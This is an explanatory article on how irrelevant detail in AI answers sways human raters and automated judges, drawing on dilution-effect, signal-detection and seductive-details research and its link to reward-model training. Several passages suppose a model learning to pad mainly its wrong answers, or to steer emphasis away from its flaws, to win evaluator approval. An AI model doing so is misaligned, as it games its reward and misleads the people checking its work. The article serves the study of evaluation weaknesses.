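# Irrelevant detail in AI explanations and its effect on human evaluators

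## What counts as irrelevant detail, and how its effect is measured

AI systems usually explain their answers, and an evaluator, who may be a customer, a paid rater or a second AI system, has to decide whether each answer is right. Irrelevant detail is material in the explanation that should not change the evaluator's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. Lawyers and psychologists studied the problem long before AI systems wrote explanations. AI researchers also study whether training teaches models to produce such detail.

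Suppose someone asks which planet in the Solar System is the hottest, and an AI system answers that it is Mercury, because Mercury is closest to the Sun. The answer is wrong, since Venus has a thick atmosphere that traps heat and makes it hotter. But the answer gives only one short reason, so a doubtful reader can check it directly. A second version keeps the same answer and reason but adds that Mercury circles the Sun in 88 days, that it has no moons, and that the spacecraft MESSENGER orbited it from 2011 to 2015. These additions are true but don't help to show which planet is hottest. They still make the answer look more like the work of someone who knows about Mercury. Adding material of this kind is padding, whether or not it is meant to affect the reader.

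### A test for irrelevance

Courts need a test of relevance because they have to decide what a jury may hear. Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, built one from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. With "the answer is correct" in place of "the defendant is guilty", it reads:

odds after the detail = (P(detail if correct) ÷ P(detail if incorrect)) × odds before the detail

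The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In one of Lempert's examples, a juror starts at even odds and learns that the culprit and the defendant both have type A blood, as does half the suspect population. The match is certain if the defendant is guilty and has a probability of one half if not, so the ratio is 2 and the probability of guilt rises from 50% to 67%. In another example, the jury learns that the defendant supports a liberal candidate in a town where one voter in ten does. If liberals are as likely as anyone else to commit the crime, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1, and the odds don't change, though the fact might still anger a conservative jury.

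Irrelevant detail has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. For example, an AI system can mention Mercury's 88-day orbit whether its answer is right or wrong. Psychologists call information diagnostic if it should change the probability that the answer is right, and nondiagnostic if it should not.

Lempert distinguishes relevance from what he calls estimation problems, where jurors misjudge the ratio between the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty and its probability if the defendant is innocent. If one assailant in 500 is a heroin addict and one non-assailant in 1,000 is, a defendant's addiction should double the odds of guilt. A juror who believes the second figure is one in 10,000 will multiply the odds by twenty. The right multiplier for irrelevant detail is 1, so any change it causes in the evaluator's verdict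 is an estimation error.

Under this definition, whether a detail is irrelevant can depend on who supplies it. For example, Mercury turns on its axis three times for every two orbits. This fact does not settle which planet is hottest, but few people know it, and those who do probably get more questions about planets right. When a stranger mentions it, it is therefore evidence of how reliable the stranger is. A language model may be able to supply the same fact whether its answer is right or wrong. In that case the fact is equally likely to accompany correct and incorrect answers, so the ratio falls to 1 and the fact is padding. In principle, one could test this by counting how often the fact appears with each kind of answer. Readers used to judging human experts may well overrate such a detail when it comes from a language model.

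A fabricated statistic is false evidence, not irrelevant detail. An explanation might state that Mercury's average surface temperature is 510 °C. This is false, but if it were true, it would show that Mercury is hotter than Venus, which averages about 465 °C. An evaluator who believes it may have reasoned well from a false premise. The distinction matters in practice because fact-checking catches the invented temperature but not the 88-day orbit, which is true but irrelevant.

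An explanation can also be long without containing irrelevant detail. The sensible test is to delete a detail and see whether the rest supports the conclusion as well as before. The case for Mercury is just as strong without the sentence about moons, so that sentence is irrelevant. But when every step of a long proof is necessary, deleting any one makes the proof fail, even though that step read alone may tell the reader almost nothing about whether the theorem holds. Lempert recognizes that items with little relevance individually can have considerable relevance together. A long proof may still tire an evaluator, but because of its length rather than any irrelevant detail.

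Background information is the hardest case because one reader may need it when another does not. An explanation for the answer "Venus" might include a paragraph on how carbon dioxide traps heat. A novice needs that paragraph to see why Venus can be hotter than a planet closer to the Sun, but an astronomer learns nothing from it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science research on explanation, connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, which include being relevant and saying no more than the exchange requires. How much the exchange requires depends on the listener. In an experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about a man charged with assault after a school fight, then explained the assault to a partner. They chose causes that they thought the partner did not already know. An experimenter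 who labels a sentence irrelevant therefore has to specify the reader.

Irrelevant detail also makes an answer longer and often more fluent, and either change might affect evaluators in the same way. Comparing a bare answer with a padded one therefore cannot by itself show that irrelevance caused the effect. A better test compares the padded answer with one of equal length whose added details are relevant. Most studies of AI explanations vary more than one of relevance, length and fluency at once.

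### How ratings become a training signal

Misjudging one answer does limited harm, but developers also use such judgments to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by scoring answers. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

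The reward model is trained on which answers people preferred, without their reasons. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose raters choose the padded version of otherwise identical answers 60% of the time. A reward model that has learned this preference accurately scores the padded version about 0.4 higher (the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40). The language model in training then receives the extra 0.4 whenever it pads, even though 40% of raters would have chosen the bare version. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and lists length bias among the known difficulties. Developers limit the damage by restricting how far training can move a model from its starting point.

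Human raters are also expensive. Lambert estimates that one preference judgment costs a dollar or more from a human, sometimes over ten, and less than a cent from an AI model. Developers therefore often use a language model instead, both to test models and to supply the reward in training. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", and the model doing the rating is an automated judge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Random disagreement averages out as labels accumulate, but a bias shared by every label remains, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that training can amplify even small systematic scoring biases. Automated judges have not replaced people entirely, and companies still regard good human data as a competitive advantage.

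### Leniency and discrimination

If evaluators accept more wrong answers when the answers are padded, they may have become more willing to accept any answer, or they may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates these two effects.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the model. On each trial an observer senses some quantity, such as the loudness of a tone or the apparent guilt of a defendant, and says yes if it exceeds a cut-off. For someone judging AI answers the quantity is how well supported the answer seems. Correct answers seem better supported on average, but both kinds vary, so the result is two overlapping bell curves. The acceptance threshold is the cut-off. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres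 of the curves in standard deviations. Let H be the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts and F the share of incorrect ones, which is the false positive rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The value c locates the threshold: zero is midway between the two curves, and a negative value means leniency.

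*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (Huang and Ferreira, 2020) gives a toy example about judging sentences, and the same arithmetic applies to evaluators judging answers. An evaluator accepts 20 of 25 correct answers (80%) and 10 of 25 incorrect ones (40%). The z values are 0.842 and −0.253, so d′ is about 1.1 and c is about −0.29. If padding lowers the threshold by 0.4 and changes nothing else, both z values rise by 0.4, to 1.242 and 0.147, which correspond to acceptance rates of 89% and 56%. The table compares this case with two other evaluators, all judging equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

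| Evaluator | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Threshold lowered by 0.4 | 89% | 56% | 67% | 1.1 | −0.69 |
| Discriminability halved | 71% | 51% | 60% | 0.55 | −0.29 |
| A stricter evaluator | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.1 | +0.29 |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of the effect of padding. Lowering the threshold reduces accuracy by only three points but raises the false positive rate by sixteen. The evaluator also accepts more correct answers, which offsets most of the loss in accuracy. The stricter evaluator has the same accuracy as the original one, with half the false positives. If padding lowered the stricter evaluator's threshold by 0.4, its accuracy would rise slightly, to 71%, even though its false positive rate would rise from 20% to 33%.

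The same thing happens with real judges. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 automated judges answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation. The explanations reduced how often the judges rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, but reduced accuracy by less than two points. These explanations were arguments for the answer, so they were not irrelevant detail in the sense above. Still, a study of padding that reported only accuracy could miss an effect of the same size.

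The distinction also affects the remedy, because telling evaluators to be stricter can undo a lowered threshold but not restore lost discriminability. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the definition of reasonable doubt in a jury's instructions changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

Where the threshold should be depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is, so a hospital and a trivia website might reasonably use different thresholds for the same answers. This is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance on AI as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes".

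Measuring either quantity requires both correct and incorrect answers, each with and without the padding. If the study pads only wrong answers, a rise in acceptance could come from leniency or from confusion. In studies of AI advice, someone who already agreed with the AI has not accepted its advice, so *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates acceptance rates only from cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's.

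The measure d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width particularly doubtful. If the widths differ, a change in leniency alone can look like a change in discriminability. The equal-width assumption can be tested with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts.

### Three premises

The worry that padding could corrupt the evaluation of AI systems depends on three premises, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

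1. Irrelevant detail shifts evaluators' verdicts.
2. The shift favours the padded answer.
3. Training on evaluators' ratings makes padding more common.

Irrelevant detail may lower an evaluator's rating of an answer as well as raise it. Psychologists have documented a dilution effect, in which nondiagnostic information makes judgments less extreme, and this could lower the rating of a well-supported answer. Extra detail can also arouse suspicion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five automated judges check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and varied how elaborately each recommendation described the checking behind it. The judges caught at least 99% of the planted errors, on average, at every level of detail. But as the descriptions grew more elaborate, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting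 96%. Two of the five hardly changed. Descriptions of checking are not entirely irrelevant, since a true one might be evidence of care, but the result shows that more detail does not always help an answer.

The premise about training needs separate evidence. Evaluators might favour padded answers without the reward model learning that preference, or developers might penalise length heavily enough to cancel the preference's effect. If evaluators rate padded answers lower, the same training would tend to remove the padding.

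None of the three premises requires intent. The learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well, so a model could learn to surround its mistakes with true facts about Mercury without planning to mislead the evaluator or even representing the evaluator.

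## The dilution effect: how irrelevant information weakens the evidence beside it

In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict a student's grades. Those told only that he studied 3 hours a week predicted poor grades, and those told only that he studied 31 hours predicted good ones. Other participants also read facts that an earlier group had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as how many plants the student kept. Their predictions were closer to the average, sometimes much closer, whether the student studied 3 hours or 31.

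Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, used a similar experiment to test whether people resist irrelevant facts better when they have to justify their judgments. They had 160 undergraduates read about a fictional student called Robert and predict his grade point average. The undergraduates were told to answer 3.0, roughly the average at Berkeley, if they felt they had no useful information. Half of the participants expected a recorded interview afterwards about how they had formed their impressions. The other half were promised complete confidentiality.

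A fact counted as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group of students rated it as having no value for predicting grades. These facts included that Robert's friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and that he had never dated one person for longer than two months. Most raters also agreed that the facts were uninformative rather than signs of an average student. If they had been signs of an average student, it would have been reasonable to move predictions toward the average.

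The table gives the mean distance between the predictions and 3.0, combining the hard-working and the idle versions of Robert.

| What participants read | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

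Irrelevant facts reduced the distance by 45% among participants who did not expect to explain themselves and by 82% among those who did. Accountable participants reacted to Robert's tennis and dating history almost as strongly as to real counterevidence, such as learning that a hard-working Robert found most of his courses boring. They were no more moderate than the others when they saw only his study hours, and they were more extreme when the extra facts supported a clear prediction, so they were not simply avoiding extreme answers.

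Participants' written notes suggest that they read meaning into irrelevant details. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness was superficial, and a third thought that playing sports showed a high energy level. People who expected to explain themselves thought harder about all the evidence, including the irrelevant details. Tetlock and Boettger found the same pattern when participants judged whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser.

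Asking paid raters to justify their verdicts may not make them resistant to padding, but it may not make them more susceptible either. *Accountability* had only ten participants in each version of each task, and *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) notes that earlier studies of professional auditors found dilution but no effect of accountability on its size.

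### Averaging instead of adding

*Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes a bead experiment that Shanteau published in 1975. Its question has a right answer, unlike the predictions about Robert, who does not exist. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and Box B held the reverse. After two white beads, participants put the probability of Box A at 69% on average. The next pair was one white and one red, which is equally likely from either box, yet the estimate fell to 64%, and after another such pair it fell to 61%. If both boxes were equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives 84% at all three points, so the estimates were too low after the first pair and the irrelevant pairs lowered them further.

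People would make this mistake if they averaged the evidence. Suppose an AI system's answer contains one sign of error, which alone would put the probability that the answer is correct at 20%. The explanation also contains a neutral fact, such as Mercury's 88-day orbit, which alone would leave the probability at 50%. The neutral fact should not change the 20% estimate, but an evaluator who averages the two gets (20 + 50) ÷ 2, or 35%. Averaging would likewise lower the estimate for a sound answer from 80% to 65%.

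The next table extends the example, with every item weighted equally in the average. The last column gives the result from Bayes' theorem if the answer starts at 50% and the items are independent.

| Evidence in the explanation | Averaging | Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| One sign of error (20%) | 20% | 20% |
| The same, with one neutral item (50%) | 35% | 20% |
| The same, with three neutral items | 42.5% | 20% |
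| The same, with three items that look mildly favourable (60%) | 50% | 46% |
| One sign of soundness (80%) | 80% | 80% |
| The same, with one neutral item | 65% | 80% |
| The same, with three items that look mildly favourable | 65% | 93% |

Neutral padding alone cannot raise a bad answer to 50%, because the average of 20% and any number of 50%s is below 50%. Three items that each look mildly favourable, at 60%, bring it to exactly 50%. Most of that increase would occur without averaging, since Bayes' theorem gives 46% for the same inputs. If the items are really irrelevant, the mistake is rating them at 60%, which is an estimation error in Lempert's sense. That error will mislead evaluators even if they combine the evidence perfectly.

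The two rules differ much more for a good answer. Mildly favourable items should make a good answer look better still, but under averaging they drag it down toward 60%. Dilution hides flaws, but it also costs sound answers support, so it helps mainly the side with the weaker case. In the example, one neutral item adds 15 points to a wrong answer and takes 15 from a right one. A system that padded every answer would lose support overall if it was right more often than wrong. To gain, it would have to pad mostly when it was wrong. (The seductive allure effect is different because it pushes ratings of explanations up instead of toward the middle.)

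Whether dilution changes a verdict depends on the evaluator's acceptance threshold. An evaluator who accepts anything above 50% makes the same decisions with or without neutral padding. A lenient evaluator who accepts anything at 40% or above will accept the bad answer once it has two neutral items, and a strict one who requires 70% will reject the good answer once it has one. Padding both answers with one neutral item also halves the gap between them, from 60 points to 30. If the random variation in the evaluator's impressions stays the same, the smaller gap lowers discriminability and leads to more mistakes.

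Evaluators may not weight every item equally, which can be roughly checked using the figures for Robert. Tetlock and Boettger selected four irrelevant facts for the task, so if participants had given each of these the same weight as the study hours, their predictions would have kept a fifth of the original distance from 3.0. Accountable participants' predictions kept 18%, close to a fifth, but the other participants' kept 55%. People who did not expect to explain themselves apparently gave the irrelevant facts some weight, though much less than the study hours.

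The clearest evidence that people do not add up the information they are given comes from drug advertisements. American rules require these to list frequent side effects as well as severe ones. Someone who adds up risks should find a drug that can cause strokes and a dry mouth at least as worrying as one that can only cause strokes. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments that tested this with 3,059 Americans. In one, participants heard either a real 78-second commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta or a version three seconds shorter that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe (5.43 against 5.62 on a seven-point scale). They also remembered more of the major side effects, so inattention does not explain the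 result.

The pooled difference was modest, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The minor side effects are also weak evidence, not strictly irrelevant detail. But the result suggests that dilution applies to criticism as well as to support. An AI system's answer could look better when a reviewer lists one fatal error alongside several spelling mistakes than when the reviewer lists only the fatal error.

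Simple averaging does not explain all the findings on dilution. Hotaling and colleagues showed 19 students blends of two men's faces and asked which of two families each face belonged to. The top and bottom halves could carry different amounts of evidence. Students were less accurate when a strong half was paired with a weak half favoring the same family than when they saw the strong half alone, as averaging predicts. But they were more accurate with two weak halves than with one, although averaging predicts no gain from adding an equally weak half. Dilution was also larger when the halves were set apart horizontally, so that students had to combine them deliberately. Hotaling and colleagues propose that people sometimes take in the whole face and sometimes sample one half at a time, gathering evidence until they have enough to decide. Written explanations are probably closer to the separated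 halves, since people read the details one after another.

*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* poses a more basic challenge. It used simple visual stimuli and asked participants how strongly the evidence favoured one conclusion over another. They judged the mixed evidence about right but overestimated the diagnostic evidence when they saw it alone, perhaps because they assumed that the missing information would agree with it. If so, irrelevant material corrects an exaggerated impression. The bead experiment does not fit this account, since participants there underestimated the diagnostic evidence even when it stood alone. The disagreement matters for studies of AI explanations because a difference in how evaluators judge a bare answer and a padded one does not show which they misjudged.

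### Similarity and conversation

Nisbett and colleagues had a different explanation, based on stereotypes. People often judge how likely something is by how well it matches a typical case, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. A student who studies three hours a week fits the usual picture of someone with poor grades. If he also plays tennis and keeps plants, he fits that picture less well, so the prediction weakens. On this account, a detail that improves the match should strengthen the prediction.

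Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found in two experiments that irrelevant details could dilute a prediction, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on how typical the details were of the category. They conclude that the 1981 experiments produced dilution because their details happened to make the person a worse fit for the category. Wearing glasses, for instance, fits the stereotype of a studious person, so it might strengthen a prediction of high grades even if it is unrelated to grades. Averaging cannot explain these results, because a neutral item should always pull the judgment toward the middle.

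If the same holds for explanations, irrelevant details that experts usually include might make an answer look more like an expert's, while odd ones would dilute it. But the evidence on typicality is mixed. In an experiment with 78 participants in Taiwan, typical details also diluted judgments, and only details that were both atypical and of a kind that is seldom informative had no effect. The similarity account also does little to explain dilution with coloured beads, where there is no obvious stereotype to match. Several processes may produce the same shift toward the middle.

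A third explanation is that participants are being reasonable. Speakers usually mention things because they matter, as Grice's maxims require, so someone who hears about Robert's tennis may assume the experimenter had a reason for including it. Users may make the same assumption about details in a chatbot's answer. If so, warning evaluators that some of the text may be irrelevant could be an easy remedy.

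Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, gave participants favourable or unfavourable information about a product, with or without irrelevant details. The irrelevant details diluted participants' judgments, except when the experimenters gave them reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. Igou and Bless concluded that dilution results partly from those rules.

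The social psychologist Markus Kemmelmeier disputes this. In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007), he reanalysed their data and found weak support for it at best. His own experiment with 224 people gave it no support, and neither did a meta-analysis of the available studies. In his experiment, only people with a strong need for structure showed dilution. Igou defended the original conclusion in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007). In his reply, *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007), Kemmelmeier rejects the objections but accepts that the role of people's motivation to think about the evidence remains an open question.

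Having someone other than the experimenter supply the irrelevant facts is one way to test the conversational account. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, gave participants a summary of a real Paris trial over a fatal assault. A reliable witness reported that the defendant had threatened the victim. Participants who read only this testimony raised their average estimate of the probability that he had committed the assault from 59% to 66%. Others also read an unreliable witness's report that the defendant took long strides and wore brightly coloured clothes. Their average estimate barely changed, from 63% to 61%. Dilution therefore still occurs when the experimenter is not the speaker. The test is not decisive, since jurors may assume that a court hears witnesses for a reason.

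The reliability of the witnesses may matter too. In a second experiment, 100 people estimated how convinced a jury would be. When a reliable witness gave the incriminating evidence, the estimate was 72%, and it fell to 64% when an unreliable witness added the irrelevant remarks. When the two witnesses swapped roles, the irrelevant remarks made no clear difference. But the incriminating evidence then came from a witness participants distrusted, so there was little support to dilute. An AI explanation differs from both cases because one source supplies both the relevant and the irrelevant material.

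Conversational assumptions may well contribute to dilution in some settings, but they are unlikely to be the whole cause. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that the information might or might not be useful, and the irrelevant facts still changed their predictions.

### Products, moral character and job applicants

Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found that irrelevant product information weakened people's belief that a product would deliver a benefit they cared about. The effect persisted after participants had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant.

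Dilution also extends to moral judgments. Across four studies with 2,535 participants, McHugh and Igou (2025), in *The Moral Dilution Effect*, found that irrelevant details made good people seem less good and bad people less bad. The result was more robust for bad people. They also found that the details did not soften judgments of bad people by making them seem more human. If judgments of AI answers had the same asymmetry, padding would raise ratings of weak answers more reliably than it lowered ratings of strong ones, but evaluators may not judge an arithmetic error the way they judge a moral failing.

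Dilution is common but not universal, and consumer research also contains exceptions. *Positively useless* reports that adding an irrelevant online review to a set of positive ones made people like the product more if the irrelevant review had a negative label, such as a one-star rating. If people averaged the reviews, they should have liked the product less. According to *The Influence of Irrelevant Features on Brand Preference*, irrelevant features can raise or lower evaluations of a product, depending on whether their presentation suits the reader's goals.

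Hiring is perhaps the closest of these settings to the evaluation of AI systems, because employers judge many candidates on a mixture of useful and useless information. *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making* (Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu, 2020) reviews the evidence and describes a study in which working adults with hiring experience said that they trusted rumours about applicants less than other information and were less likely to use them. They then judged applicants the same way whether or not a claim reached them as a rumour. This gap between what people said and what they did resembles Meyvis and Janiszewski's result, although a rumour is unverified evidence rather than irrelevant detail.

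Dalal and colleagues also report that irrelevant information tends to make people more confident without making them more accurate. But Tetlock and Boettger found that participants were less confident when given irrelevant facts. So an evaluator's confidence isn't a reliable sign of whether padding has affected them.

Automating a decision does not necessarily keep irrelevant information from influencing it. Amazon trained a résumé-screening system on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and the system learned to prefer male candidates. Dalal and colleagues use the case to warn that algorithms trained on past human decisions can inherit people's reliance on irrelevant information. Reward models run the same risk because they are trained on human judgments.

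### What reduces dilution

In three experiments with 259 participants, reported in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Kemmelmeier (2004) found that telling people to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants removed the irrelevant items before making their judgment. The failure of the instructions also counts against the conversational account, because someone who has just classified a fact as irrelevant has no reason to keep assuming that the speaker meant it to matter.

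The equivalent for AI explanations is to have evaluators strike out irrelevant sentences and then judge what remains. This takes more effort than a warning, and it works only if evaluators can recognise the padding. That was easy for the participants in these experiments, because most people can see that tennis has little to do with grades. But a novice reading about planetary atmospheres may not know which sentences bear on the answer.

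Emphasising the important information may have a similar effect to deleting the rest. In their last experiment, Sivanathan and Kakkar described a fictional sleeping pill with four major side effects, including memory loss and suicidal thoughts. Adding headache and dry mouth lowered the average severity rating from 5.85 to 5.52. When the major side effects appeared in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, the rating returned to 5.84. But someone has to know which items are important before highlighting them. An AI system that chooses what to emphasise in its own answer can draw attention away from the flaw as easily as toward it.

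Dalal and colleagues recommend that employers collect the same valid information about every applicant, through structured interviews and standard tests, and combine the scores with a simple formula instead of having people weigh them. Such formulas have outperformed human judges, although the people who make hiring decisions tend to dislike them. Less drastically, employers can give decision-makers formal rules for using each source of information, or show them which information they have been relying on, since people are poor at recognizing this themselves.

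Dalal and colleagues also suggest asking decision-makers to consider why their first choice might be wrong. A 2004 experiment in Taiwan compared this with other ways of thinking about the evidence. Some participants expected to explain their judgment to others, some tried to be unbiased, and others thought about how the judgment related to their values or to the impression they would make. Another group had no special instruction. The dilution effect disappeared only among participants who considered the opposite conclusion. The experimenters suggest this is because the opposite conclusion gives people a second reference point for correcting their judgment.

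The instruction to be unbiased failed, much as Kemmelmeier's instruction to discriminate did. Telling evaluators to be unbiased gives them a goal but no method for handling a particular fact. Asking them why an answer might be wrong gives them something specific to look for, and a fact about Mercury's orbit doesn't help them find it. An evaluator working alone has to think of the opposing case, whereas in a debate a second AI system would supply it.

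## Seductive details and the appeal of irrelevant science

Psychologists use similar names for two different effects of irrelevant material. Seductive details are interesting asides that cause readers to learn less about the main topic. The seductive allure effect is that people tend to rate an explanation as better when it contains irrelevant science, usually neuroscience. Both effects could influence someone evaluating a padded AI answer. The evaluator might follow the argument less well, which would probably lower discriminability, and like it more, which would lower the acceptance threshold.

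### What interesting asides do to learning

Research on seductive details goes back to a 1989 experiment by Garner and colleagues, described in *Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021). Participants read either a passage that kept to its topic or a version with interesting side facts added. The experimenters then asked them for just the really important information. Of those who read the plain passage, 93% reported every main idea, compared with 43% of those who read the version with side facts. The second group tended to list side facts among the important points.

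But the version with side facts was nearly 40% longer, so its readers may have forgotten main ideas simply because they had more to read. Later experimenters therefore compared interesting asides with dull ones of about the same length. In one set of experiments, readers recalled the main content equally well with either kind, so if asides harm recall, dull ones may harm it just as much. But readers of the interesting asides did worse on tests of transfer (applying what they had learned to new questions).

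Psychologists have offered several explanations for the harm. Many of the experiments use a lesson on how lightning forms, with added details about what lightning does to people, such as swimmers on a beach. These details may draw attention away from the main text. They may also interrupt the chain of causes, so that readers who reach the falling ice crystals have forgotten how the cloud formed. Or they may mislead readers about the topic, so that those who think the text is about the dangers of lightning organise it around injuries instead of electrical charge. Cognitive load theory offers a more general explanation, which is that working memory can hold only a few items at once and the added details take up some of the space. Psychologists call this wasted effort extraneous load.

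Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*. Nearly 250 participants had six and a half minutes to study the lightning lesson. For three of the four groups, the page also contained five colour photographs with captions about the consequences of lightning strikes. Participants then wrote down everything they had learned about how lightning forms and could score up to nine points.

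People who saw no photographs scored 2.56 on average, and people who saw them without any warning scored 1.77. A third group, who read beforehand that the photographs were irrelevant and would not come up in the test, scored 2.48, so the warning removed nearly all of the loss. The last group read only that the photographs dealt with a separate topic. They scored 2.09, which was not reliably better than the group with no warning.

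Kienitz and colleagues conclude that the details do harm mainly when readers mistake them for part of the lesson and build their understanding around them. Readers who knew the photographs were irrelevant reported spending less of their time on them. But the result would look much the same if people skipped captions they knew would not be on the test. The groups did not differ reliably on transfer.

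The average harm from seductive details is fairly small. Tislar and Steelman summarise two earlier meta-analyses. Rey (2012) covered 39 studies and found average losses of 0.30 standard deviations in recall and 0.48 in transfer, although only 11 studies clearly supported the effect and 15 did not. Sundararajan and Adesope (2020) covered 58 studies with over 7,500 students. Seductive details lowered scores by 0.37 standard deviations in experiments that measured only recall, and by 0.41 in those that measured both recall and transfer. Six results on transfer alone showed no significant loss.

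A newer meta-analysis, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026), puts the average loss at only 0.16 standard deviations, based on 177 effect sizes from 50 studies. The journal version, with Cheng Chao as first author, appeared in *Educational Psychology Review* and covers more than 20,000 students, according to East China Normal University's *Associate Professor Wang Zhe and PhD Student Cheng Chao Publish High-Impact Research* (2026). A loss of 0.16 would put the average reader of the embellished text at about the 44th percentile of people who read the plain one, compared with about the 34th for a loss of 0.41.

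According to the 2026 analysis, the details do harm mainly by increasing extraneous load. Kienitz and colleagues found no such link in their data, but pooled data can reveal a link too weak to detect in one experiment.

Most of the experiments in the 2020 analysis used sessions of six to 12 minutes, as Washington State University notes in *Seductive details inhibit learning*. This is a serious limitation for a teacher planning an hour-long class, but it matters less for AI explanations, since few people spend an hour on one answer. Sundararajan and Adesope also found that seductive details did more harm on paper than in digital formats, which suggests the effect on people reading AI answers could be at the lower end.

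### Labelling the irrelevant parts

A warning can work even if it does not tell readers to ignore anything. Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals*, gave 195 students a text on how coral reefs form. Three of the four groups also read five short paragraphs on the uses and benefits of corals. Two of these groups saw the extra paragraphs in grey boxes, and their instructions explained what the boxes meant.

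| Version of the text | Transfer score (out of 6) | Interest in the text (out of 56) | Seconds spent on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra paragraphs | 2.90 | 37.9 | 160 |
| Extra paragraphs, unmarked | 1.82 | 42.5 | 251 |
| Extra paragraphs boxed as a separate topic | 2.96 | 41.7 | 235 |
| Extra paragraphs boxed as a separate topic and irrelevant | 2.40 | 41.7 | 223 |

The unmarked paragraphs cut the transfer score by more than a third, and labelling them as a separate topic restored it. Students in the group with that label said they had read about 86% of the boxed text, so they had not simply skipped it. Also telling students that the boxes were irrelevant brought no further benefit, and the score was lower, though the difference was not statistically significant.

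Labelling the details as a separate topic helped with corals but not reliably with lightning, and the details harmed transfer in one experiment and recall in the other. Wesenberg and colleagues suggest that the photographs in the lightning lesson already looked separate from the text, so a label added little. They say their finding needs replication before anyone bases practical advice on it.

The unmarked paragraphs made the text more interesting to students but left them less able to use what it taught. A rater who chose between the first two versions by interest would pick the one that taught less. However, students who were more interested scored higher, which offset part of the harm.

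Highlighting the relevant parts has worked less well than labelling the irrelevant ones. Wesenberg and colleagues review experiments in which neither putting keywords in bold or italics nor numbering the steps of a causal chain significantly reduced the harm. The bold red type that worked in Sivanathan and Kakkar's drug experiment marked items in a short list, not steps in a process. Questions given in advance have helped readers recall the main ideas, but stating the learning objectives has not reliably helped. Tislar and Steelman gave 132 undergraduates a lesson on plate tectonics, with interesting and dull details matched for length and reading level. The interesting details harmed recall only when the lesson began with its objectives, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

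The successful labels marked exactly which passages readers could ignore, whereas Kemmelmeier's unsuccessful instruction left people to find the irrelevant facts themselves. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to do the labelling, as with highlighting.

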